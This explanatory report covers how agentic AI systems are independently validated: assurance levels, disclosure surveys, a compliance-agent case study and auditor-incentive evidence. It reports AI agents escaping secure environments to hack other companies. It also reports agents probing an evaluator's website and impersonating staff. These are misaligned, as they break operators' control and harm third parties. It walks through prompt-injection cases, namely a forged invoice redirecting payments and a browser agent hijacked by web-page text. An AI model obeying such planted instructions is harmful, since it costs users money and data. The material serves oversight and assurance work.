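# Third-party validation, common standards and regulatory routes for agentic AI systems

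## What third-party validation of an AI agent is

In third-party validation of an AI agent, someone who did not build the agent and is not buying or deploying it checks a stated claim about it against evidence. An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools, memory and permissions that let it pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision. The claim might be that the agent pays only suppliers on an approved list, or that an employee can stop it mid-task. The validator may be an audit firm, a test laboratory, a non-profit evaluator or a public institute.

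Third-party validation is ordinary outside AI. Laboratories test electrical goods, accountants audit company books, and inspectors visit food plants. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with contributors from more than two dozen organisations, that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, financial statements or food supply chains. They add that publishing more information would not close the gap by itself, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

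### Why testing the model does not settle how the agent behaves

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent", but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a workable test with four conditions for its survey of 30 widely used products. The system had to do most of a task without user input, turn a high-level goal into steps (at least three tool calls in a row on its own), have write access to a computer, and cope with loosely worded instructions across different tasks. Write access accounts for much of the difference in safety between agents and chatbots, because an agent can make a payment itself, while a chatbot only produces text that a person may or may not act on.

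A company's purchasing agent, for example, reads invoices and can release payments. It is built around a language model. The surrounding software passes the model an invoice and a list of available tools, carries out any tool call in the model's output, passes back the result, and repeats until the job ends. The tools are the email inbox, the supplier database and a connection to the bank. Memory holds notes from earlier jobs. Permissions determine which accounts the agent can use and the amount above which a person has to approve a payment.

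Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to update the supplier's bank details before paying. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that the agent reads. A tester who has only the model can measure how often its output follows the planted instruction, but that rate is a poor measure of how much money would be lost. If the payment tool rejects any account number absent from the supplier database, the model may do no harm even if it follows the instruction every time. But following it just once in 100 times may do great harm if nobody signs off payments and the agent's memory carries the false account number into every later invoice from that supplier.

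An agent is also more likely to make a mistake on a job with more steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and nothing catches them. It would score 99% on a test made up of single questions, but its chance of completing a 40-step job without a mistake would be 0.99^40, or about 0.67, so roughly one job in three would contain a mistake. This is only an illustration, because real agents sometimes recover from errors and real errors cluster.

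The products in the index illustrate this. Almost all of them run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, yet they differ widely in what they do without the user's approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own workflow agents, also supports only OpenAI models. Its agents require approval by default, but those that start on a trigger, such as a change in a database, can run in the background without it. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, proceeds on its own once the user has sent a request. Security researchers found in 2025 that text on a malicious web page could work as a command to Comet, and that crafted links could extract data from connected services. Testing the model by itself would not reveal such a leak, because no services would be connected to it.

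Staufer and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model, and that regulators and buyers who rely on model documentation risk false assurance. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of judging a whole system by a test of one component. They would examine the developer's computing hardware and governance practices as well as the agent.

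Model tests are still useful. Because most agents rely on a few model families, evaluators can learn something about nearly every agent by testing a handful of models. But no one is clearly responsible for the remaining work. A platform provider like HubSpot cannot anticipate every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose between model providers, so the component customers can replace may be the one outsiders have tested most.

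### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave), "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and warned that the words risk losing their meaning. Four terms are worth distinguishing, and the example of an electric drill shows how they differ.

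| Term | Meaning | For an electric drill | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what the product does | A laboratory overloads the drill and measures the heat | A tester feeds in forged invoices and counts the wrongful payments |
| Audit | A structured review against stated criteria, ending in a signed opinion | An inspector compares factory records with the quality rules | An auditor compares logs and access rights with the written payment policy |
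| Certification | A third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard | The laboratory certifies the drill and authorises its mark | A certifier states that the agent meets a named standard |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a validator is competent and impartial | A public authority recognises the laboratory | A supervisory body recognises the certifier |

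Accreditation applies to whoever checks a product, not to the product itself. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) defines it as formal recognition by an authoritative body that someone is competent to carry out specific tasks.

All of these belong to conformity assessment, the umbrella term for showing that something meets specified requirements. *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, published by the British standards body BSI, lists "validation" as one function alongside testing, inspection and verification. ISO (2020) added validation to its defined terms only in that edition. For agents, a broader sense is more useful because checking even a simple claim tends to take some testing, some document review and some judgement, so "validation" here covers the whole process.

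Checks also differ by who does them. The maker does a first-party check, the buyer does a second-party check, and a body independent of both does a third-party check. ANSI counts a testing laboratory as independent if it has no interest in the organisation that supplies the object it tests and no user's interest in the object itself. For the purchasing agent, the vendor's own tests are first-party, a trial by the customer's finance department on last year's invoices is second-party, and tests by an independent laboratory are third-party.

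This scheme is less clear-cut for agents when the customer helps build them. On platforms like HubSpot's, the customer writes part of the instructions and sets the permissions, so its trial of the agent is partly a check on its own work. Also, not every outside expert who works with a developer counts as a validator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three jobs for outside assessors of models: confirming the developer's own evaluations, testing the safety claims by different methods, and supplementing the developer's staff when it lacks expertise or capacity. Supplementing staff is useful, but by the Forum's own account it is less about evaluating safety claims. A buyer who reads that "external experts took part in testing" cannot tell which of these jobs they did.

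### The chain from standard to supervisor

The drill shows how the pieces in the table fit together. A standards body writes the test and sets the limits the drill has to stay within. A private laboratory runs the test and, if the drill passes, certifies it and authorises the manufacturer to apply the laboratory's registered mark. OSHA, the US regulator for workplace safety, recognises private laboratories for this work, each for a particular list of test standards. A site manager who buys the drill doesn't need to know any of this, because the mark shows that a laboratory recognised by a public authority certified the drill to a published standard.

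For agents, the least developed part of validation is the first, the standard itself. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 40 benchmarks on some aspect of agent safety published between April 2023 and March 2026. But a benchmark yields a score, and a standard must also set the test conditions and the passing score. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that technical standards for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models are lacking, which makes results hard to compare. Governments are at a similar stage with agents. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a joint exercise with countries including Singapore, Japan, Canada and Kenya that aimed to "work towards" common best practices for testing agents.

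Validators are scarce. The Forum, whose members are the companies under assessment, says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Its claim is harder to discount because Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluation organisations and would gain from more auditing, also name increasing the number of auditors as one of the most urgent problems.

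Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for all but 5 of the 30 agents, but most of these standards don't cover how the agent itself behaves. The usual ones are SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which deal with how a company protects information, and ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, which deals with how an organisation runs its AI work. A vendor can hold all three without any outsider having tested its agent, for example by sending a purchasing agent a forged invoice. Buyers have no generally accepted certificate for the agent's behaviour.

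No system for supervising AI validators existed when Brundage and colleagues wrote, so they recommended an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees the accounting firms that audit US public companies. California's SB 813, a 2026 law under which the state designates AI auditors, provides some of this supervision within the state. But accreditation also depends on test standards, which is why OSHA's recognition of a laboratory covers named standards. A body that accredits agent validators before such standards exist can assess their credentials and independence but has little to judge their test results against.

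### How much validation happens now

The best baseline is the survey by Staufer and colleagues. They narrowed 95 candidates to 30 agents (12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms) and recorded 45 fields of information on each, using public material available as of 31 December 2025. They ran no tests of their own.

The paper found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. It lists third-party testing as documented for three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. The other four are in neither group, possibly because partial evidence doesn't fit either one well. For example, HubSpot commissioned a penetration test of Breeze (an attempt by hired specialists to break in) but published neither method nor results, and the entry for Claude Code cites a red-teaming benchmark from the documentation of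 the underlying model. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the seven agents outside the 23 had passed third-party testing.

Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which the developer describes a system's risks and the tests run on it, while nine had published capability benchmark scores. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. Enterprise platforms, where a company would most likely get a purchasing agent, had the largest share of empty fields, at 66% compared with 44% for chat products. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that many developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath".

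These figures count only what companies disclosed, so they would miss a test whose report a vendor showed only to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% responded and only four offered substantive comments, so some undercounting is likely. However, the selection favoured large and prominent developers, and the largest AI companies had the fullest safety reporting in the sample, so a survey of smaller vendors could well find less disclosure.

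The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same pattern, with ample information on capabilities and little on safety. In June 2026 the index's home page still presented the 2025 edition, so no newer count replaces these figures. There are signs of movement at individual companies. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. Neither finding covers the enterprise products that other firms build on those companies' models.

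### Why demand rose in 2026

Companies began adopting AI agents before anyone asked who was checking them. Staufer and colleagues cite, with a caution about hype, a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The risks became concrete in 2026, when agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The sameary issue reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but chose not to release it. Third-party evaluations also caused problems. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that agents in one such evaluation probed the research group's site in October and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data.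 New state laws and a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors added official pressure.

Whether anyone can meet that demand depends on the answers to three questions. The first is whether validators can be independent, get enough access, and finish before the agent has changed. The second is what common standards for agents would contain, given that the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The third is how the law can keep information moving between developers, validators, regulators and the public, when a developer that discloses a fault may expose itself to liability.

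## Stating the claim, the system's boundary and how long the result holds

A validator cannot check the statement "our purchasing agent is safe", because nobody has said what would make it false. The vendor has to replace it with narrower claims that evidence could contradict. Suppose the purchasing agent described above handles 200 invoices a day, may release payments of up to $5,000 on its own, and sends larger ones to an employee for approval. Three claims would then cover most of what a finance department worries about: the agent rarely makes a wrong payment, it never acts outside its permissions, and it leaves a complete record of what it did.

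### Turning "safe" into checkable claims

The claim about wrong payments needs a number, such as "no more than 1 invoice in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment". At 200 invoices a day and 250 working days a year, that allows 50 wrong payments a year, which some buyers would accept and others wouldn't. The vendor and the validator also have to agree on what "wrong" means. Paying the wrong account or paying the same invoice twice is clearly wrong, but an invoice for goods that never arrived may look perfect to an agent that cannot see the warehouse records. They also have to specify which invoices the number covers. A rate measured on last year's genuine invoices is weak evidence of the rate on forged ones, because a fraudster whose first forgery fails can reword it and try again, so forgeries need a separate claim. A vendor that claims a lower error rate needs more test invoices to support it.

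A $40 mistake and a $4,900 mistake also count equally in an error rate. The payment limit helps less than it seems to because it applies to each payment, not to the total. Two hundred payments of $5,000 in one day would add up to $1 million. A buyer who wants to know the largest possible loss needs a daily cap and a claim that the cap works.

The claim "the agent never acts outside its permissions" is hard to support by testing, because one counterexample refutes it and no number of clean runs proves it. The validator will learn more by finding out what enforces the permissions. If the bank connection rejects any payment above $5,000, whatever the model's output, the validator can read that rule and try to get around it. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the vendor can honestly claim only a low rate of violations. The permissions may also be too loose. An agent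 limited to $5,000 per payment could still pay a $12,000 invoice in three instalments of $4,000, so the claim should cover the total paid per invoice.

To check that the agent's log is complete, the validator can compare it with a record that the agent does not control. Every payment on the bank statement should have a matching log entry, and a single payment without one refutes the claim. This doesn't work for actions that leave no trace elsewhere, like opening an email. For those, the validator has to examine the logging software.

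These claims call for different kinds of work. Buck, writing about third-party risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts, for example by running a test, from analysing existing evidence, and doubts that one organisation should necessarily do both, since the skills may be very different. Measuring the rate of wrong payments means generating facts, while judging whether the vendor's access rules support its claim about permissions is mostly analysis. A vendor that asks only for "a validation" may get a competent review of its paperwork when it needed a test with forged invoices.

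### Choosing what to validate

The validator can examine the model, the agent as one customer has deployed it, or the organisation behind it.

| Object | What the validator can learn | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How often it misreads an amount or follows an instruction hidden in an invoice | Payment limits, tools, memory and the employee who approves large payments |
| Agent as deployed | How often money goes to the wrong place under one customer's settings | Other customers' settings, later updates, the vendor's handling of incidents |
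| Organisation | Whether the vendor tests updates, restricts staff access and investigates errors | Whether the agent pays the right supplier |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to treat the whole company as the most important thing to assess, to guard against the abstraction errors described above. Several of these errors could easily happen with a purchasing agent. The vendor might sell a standard edition and a custom edition with wider permissions, but show the validator only the standard one. The validator might test a trial copy with stricter filters than the live version. The vendor might protect the product well but not the internal systems where it keeps customers' bank credentials. Or two agents might each pass when tested alone but fail together, if one adds a forged supplier to the approved list and the other pays it.

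A validator who examines only the company must assume that good processes lead to good behaviour. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a framework that assesses both processes and behaviour, using interviews with people from managers to end users and an examination of data, models and test results. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and on a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and report early evidence that using it revealed problems specific to each. They did not test whether better processes cause better outcomes. They take this as widely accepted and say that a rigorous test would need long studies across many fields. Evidence that a vendor is well run therefore supports a claimed error rate only indirectly.

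Broader evaluation targets are also harder to measure. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that going from a model to a system to several interacting agents introduces "a lot more sources of variance". A test of the purchasing agent could give a different result on another day if the emails in the inbox or the notes in memory had changed.

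For the three claims above, the agent as deployed is still the right thing to assess, because all three concern what happens to one customer's money. Evidence about the organisation helps in judging whether the next update will get the same care as the version under test. A purchasing agent usually involves three organisations: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that built the agent and the customer that set the permissions. A report that covers "the organisation" should specify which one it means.

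### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two validators can reach the same conclusion about an agent with very different grounds for confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels depend partly on how much access the validator has. With black-box access, the validator sends inputs to a system and sees its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's internals, and white-box access adds a full view, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

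| Level | Duration | Access to the system | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with several versions and settings | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, with samples of training and testing logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
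| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

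At AAL-1, the validator runs its own tests on one system, reads a limited set of internal documents and otherwise relies heavily on formal statements from the company. This is enough to find dangerous capabilities that appear under standard test methods, or glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation, but not capabilities that take skill to draw out, differences between what the documents describe and what staff actually do, or anything the company has deliberately hidden. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular danger. In some other fields, an engagement this limited would not count as an audit.

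An AAL-2 validator bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that the model it tested is the one customers are using. It can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

At AAL-3, the validator has authority to examine any system, process or decision over several years, with automated monitoring throughout, and is paid by someone other than the company. This should uncover most concealment, but it could still miss problems such as compromised monitoring equipment, tampered hardware or collusion between several parties.

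AAL-4 is for people who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses like verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check one another's conclusions, inspect sites without notice and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. A completely new method of evasion could still defeat these checks.

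The levels measure depth but don't tell a buyer what kind of work the validator did. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Buck classifies the same review as analysis of evidence, and criticizes *Frontier AI Auditing* for not separating such work from work that generates new facts. A buyer who sees "AAL-1" on a report would still have to ask whether the validator tested anything.

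Brundage and colleagues wrote the levels for companies that train frontier models, and much of the detail doesn't suit a vendor that rents its model from one of them. The higher levels involve accounting for computing power to find secret training runs, which is pointless if the vendor trains nothing. Even AAL-1 is awkward because it calls for the ability to compare several versions of the model, read its intermediate reasoning and switch off its safety filters, and the model's developer would have to grant much of that access. The vendor's validator would have to rely on someone else's tests of the model and list that reliance as an assumption.

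Cost is another obstacle. A vendor with 200 customers could split the cost of an AAL-1 engagement among them at $1,500 to $3,000 each, but this would pay for testing the common product, not each customer's permissions. But some claims about a purchasing agent are much easier to check than claims about a frontier model. Wrong payments can be counted, the bank keeps its own record, and a validator can read a payment rule in an afternoon. A validator may therefore be able to support a narrow claim strongly without any white-box access.

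The idea of grading a result by how much the validator took on the company's word does transfer to agents. So does the AAL-2 check that the tested system and the live one are the same. For an agent, that check should cover the instructions, tools and permissions as well as the model. But it would be misleading for a vendor to advertise "AAL-2" for an agent before someone has rewritten the level for agents.

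### What ends a result's validity

A validation describes the agent as it was during the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Some changes undermine only some of the claims, so a vendor that keeps its claims separate can avoid repeating the whole validation.

| Change to the purchasing agent | Wrong-payment rate | Permissions | Record |
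|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Test again | Holds if software outside the model enforces the limits | Usually holds |
| New tool for editing supplier details | Test again | Test the new tool's limits | Check that the log captures its use |
| Payment limit raised to $20,000 | Test on invoices that an employee used to approve | Restate the claim and test again | Holds |
| Looser filter on incoming email | Test again with forged invoices | Holds if software outside the model enforces the limits | Holds |

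Some changes happen without the vendor releasing anything. The agent's memory may fill up, the customer may take on suppliers who write in another language, or the model's developer may update the version it hosts. There are several ways to deal with this, each with an obvious weakness.

A fixed expiry date is easy for buyers to understand. But if the vendor changes the model every two months, a one-year certificate will refer to an outdated version for ten of its twelve months.

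Re-testing whenever the system changes avoids this, if someone decides which changes count. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes in ways that mean it no longer meets the requirements. For AI, Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new certification. A vendor that pays for each re-test has a reason to call its changes minor.

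Medical regulation offers a compromise, the pre-agreed change plan. A manufacturer of an AI-based device can submit a plan to the US Food and Drug Administration that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and the risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The vendor of an AI purchasing agent could agree with its validator that a new model version goes live only if its error rate on a set of test invoices stays below 1 in 1,000. The validator should keep the invoices secret so that the vendor can't tune the agent to them. Such a plan suits routine model updates but not the addition of a tool that nobody anticipated when signing it. If the vendor runs the tests, as device manufacturers do, the buyer is relying on a first-party check between validations.

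With continuous monitoring, software watches the live agent and raises an alert when its behaviour or settings move outside the tested range. Brundage and colleagues would link this to a "live certification", which lists the conditions it depends on and is flagged or downgraded when one of them changes. Monitoring can catch unannounced changes, but it may detect a wrong payment only after the money has gone, and it only works for errors that software can recognise.

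The methods work best in combination. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each thing according to how fast it changes: once or twice a year for a company's governance, after each event for releases and incidents, and continuously for behaviour and settings. For the purchasing agent, this could mean automatic checks of payee accounts and daily totals, a change plan for model updates, and a new test for any new tool or wider permission. An expiry date would still help if someone fails to report a change.

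### The Bretton AI validation

An example from 2026 shows how much of this a buyer can currently find out. Bretton AI sells compliance agents to banks and other financial companies. The agents check who a customer is, look for signs of money laundering and screen names against sanctions lists. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, Bretton announced that these agents had completed an independent model validation by Kaufman Rossin, a US accounting and advisory firm.

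Kaufman Rossin examined the agents' accuracy and stability, whether a reader can trace and understand their decisions, how Bretton monitors them and manages changes, and how it governs model risk. Kaufman Rossin also compared Bretton's approach with industry practice and regulatory guidance. This is closer to validating an agent and the organisation behind it than to testing a model. Jason Chorlins, a principal at Kaufman Rossin, approved of a design that combines a language model's reasoning with fixed rules, standard output formats and mandatory human review before any final decision. His approval therefore applies to agents whose work a person checks, and a bank that removed the human review to save time could not rely on it.

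The account in The Paypers contains no error rate, sample size, software version, length of engagement or expiry date. It also leaves unclear whether Kaufman Rossin ran its own tests or reviewed Bretton's, and neither company appears to have published the report. Without these details, outsiders can't place the work on the AAL scale or tell which update would make it obsolete. Buck calls a conclusion that rests on unpublished facts "evidence-laundering". He doesn't mean this as an insult, because the practice lets a company share a conclusion without revealing its secrets. Banks that buy from Bretton may well see more under a confidentiality agreement.

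The vendor's own blog is more informative about performance. *Moving an agent to production* (Thompson, 2026) reports results from one of Bretton's internal validation cycles, which tested an agent that finds details such as a person's country or date of birth on about 1,000 synthetic records. For people, the agent got 2,665 of 2,803 values right (95%), with 94 false positives and 44 missed values. It was right 98.6% of the time when it named a country, but 94.2% when it named a region within a country. Thompson, who leads applied AI at Bretton, writes that material changes, a meaningful drop in performance or failures reported by customers can trigger a new validation. These triggers are sensible, but she doesn't define "material". The figures are also first-party results for one agent on synthetic data.

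*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) describes a model-level test of 14 AI models on money-laundering investigations, in which the best pass rate was 43%. This doesn't contradict Thompson's 95%, because finding someone's date of birth is much easier than completing an investigation, and it doesn't refute Kaufman Rossin's conclusion about agents that work with rules and human reviewers. But it makes the missing error rate more important, because if the models get most investigations wrong, a bank needs to know how many of those errors the rules and reviewers catch.

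A bank also learns little from the phrase "regulatory guidance" about the standard Kaufman Rossin applied. The main US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, as set out in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC states that the new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly. It also withdrew an earlier statement on models used for anti-money-laundering compliance. A validator can still use the general principles but has to decide for itself how they apply to an agent.

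Results can also be out of date by the time buyers hear of them. Kaufman Rossin finished an earlier validation, of ThetaRay's transaction monitoring and sanctions screening software, in August 2025, and ThetaRay announced it at a trade event in late October. A developer can replace an agent's underlying model within two months, so an announcement should give the test date and the version tested.

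Another reason to want the full report is that Kaufman Rossin, which validated the agents, also has a commercial interest in their success. Bretton AI (2026) announced in June that the firm was delivering Bretton's product to its own advisory clients, and quoted Kaufman Rossin's head of investigations calling the pairing "a match made in heaven".

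## Choosing and paying an independent validator

Kaufman Rossin's stake in Bretton's success is easy to see because Bretton advertised it. Most validation involves a more ordinary conflict of interest, because the company being examined chooses and pays the validator. A validator who finds too many faults may lose the next contract to someone more lenient. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters and what reduces it comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

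### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to its pollution regulator. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and waste water, and reports the readings. The rules required audit teams to include members with relevant degrees, renew their certification every two years and cover at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings.

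Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants, picked at random. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time) from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. The fee depended on accuracy in the second year, when the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

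The other plants carried on as before, and near the end of the second year the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of them. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 44.3% of the colleges' readings broke the limit but only 15.5% of the auditors' readings did, so auditors reported roughly a third of the violations. Many had probably not taken the measurements at all. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory.

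Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. By the same rough calculation, auditors reported about 86% of violations. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extreme readings among the other plants inflate this figure, and capping them lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because a truthful report was likely to lead to punishment only for plants far over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more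 than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped on their own, though the researchers did not randomise when they started. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment. They also warn that two years may be too short to see whether the people doing the repeat checks would begin to collude with the auditors.

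### What carries over to AI

AI validators face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. Those auditors had degrees, certificates and a rotation rule, but most violations still went unreported. Training and certifying AI validators would not by itself remove the incentive behind this.

Repeat checks could work for agents too. If a second laboratory re-ran a fifth of the tests on a purchasing agent for a fifth of the original fee, the check would add $60,000 to a $300,000 engagement, the low end of the AAL-1 estimate above. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for frontier AI, with companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers paying for public assessments of how good audits and auditors are.

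Gujarat's unannounced repeat visits are also worth copying. Plants knew when the auditor would come and could run their filters just for that day. A vendor that knows the test dates could tighten its email filter or lower its payment limits for a week. A second, unannounced test of the live agent would catch this.

Paying validators for accuracy would be harder. Competent people who measure the same pipe should get nearly the same number, which can be checked against a legal limit, but competent testers of the same agent may write different forged invoices and reach different error rates. A bonus for agreement would then penalize a tester who found a fault if the second tester found nothing. Paying for accuracy therefore requires a common test, which agents mostly lack. The tested version must also stay available, because the vendor may have changed the model by the time the second laboratory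 begins.

Random assignment depends on having many interchangeable auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, and a visit took about a day. An AI validator may need weeks to learn how an agent works, so changing validators every year would waste much of the fee. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn about a client, such as when a financial auditor has to learn a client's books.

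The regulator's power is the hardest thing to reproduce. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, yet only about 70% of those in the experiment submitted one in the first year. The researchers suspect that the dirtiest plants were among those that did not. Where validation of agents is voluntary, vendors with something to hide can avoid it even more easily, and better payment rules cannot help if an agent is never submitted.

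### Who chooses and who pays

Who chooses the validator may well matter more than who pays. A vendor that pays a fixed fee to a validator it did not choose and cannot dismiss has little to offer in return for a favorable report. The Gujarat experiment cannot confirm this because it changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them.

| Who pays | Who would choose the validator | Advantage | Weakness |
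|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The vendor | Easy to arrange | Lenient validators win more work |
| A pooled fund | Whoever runs the fund | The fee does not depend on the result | Someone has to fill the fund |
| The vendor or the state, under a regulator's rules | The regulator | The vendor cannot shop around | Needs legal authority and enough validators |
| Insurers or large buyers | The insurer or the buyers | They lose money if the validator misses a fault | They may ignore harm to anyone else |

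Vendors normally pay their own validators. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. To reduce the risk in frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between a developer and an auditor in either direction. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay, which seems right because disclosure tells a buyer about a conflict without removing it. Credit ratings offer another partial remedy. In 2008 rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work up front. This makes it harder for a client to pay only for a rating it likes, but the client can still go elsewhere next time.

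A pooled fund breaks the link between the fee and the result. The experiment doesn't show that companies would pay into one, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Validating agents would also cost much more. If 50 vendors each paid $120,000 a year, the fund would have $6 million, enough for 20 engagements at $300,000. Each vendor would get a full validation once every two and a half years, which is far too seldom for a product that changes every few months. The fund would have to pay for narrower tests or concentrate on the agents that can do the most damage.

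A regulator could assign validators and still make the vendor pay. This would keep public spending low and stop vendors from shopping around, but it would work badly if only two or three validators understand payment agents and one of them also does consulting for the vendor. The regulator could instead give the vendor a short list and fix the fee. California has independence rules for the auditors it designates under SB 813.

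Large buyers have a more direct reason to want the truth, since their money is at risk. Credit ratings offer some evidence here too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. If 20 large customers of a purchasing agent shared an AAL-1 engagement, each would pay $15,000 to $30,000. The vendor's other customers would benefit without paying, which gives every buyer a reason to wait for others to pay. Buyers aren't perfectly neutral either, since a finance director who has just replaced half a department with the agent may not welcome a bad report.

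Many buyers will prefer to require validation and let the vendor pay for it. An adviser to companies, writing in the Observer in October 2026, urges the largest banks, health systems and retailers to agree on minimum terms for AI vendors, within the limits of antitrust law. The terms would include independent test results that suit the intended use, and a right to suspend the agent while the vendor fixes a problem. This would create demand for validation but would not make the validator independent, because a vendor that needs a report to win a contract has a strong incentive to look for a lenient validator. Buyers could fix this with little effort by naming the validators whose reports they will accept.

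Definitions differ on whether a validator paid by the vendor counts as a third party. Under ANSI's scheme, described above, a paid laboratory can qualify if it has no interest in the vendor. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls an auditor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses. The paper reserves "third-party" for reviewers without such a contract, but acknowledges that the line is often unclear in practice. A buyer who sees "third-party validated" on a website should therefore ask who hired the validator.

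### When the validator's tools share the agent's weaknesses

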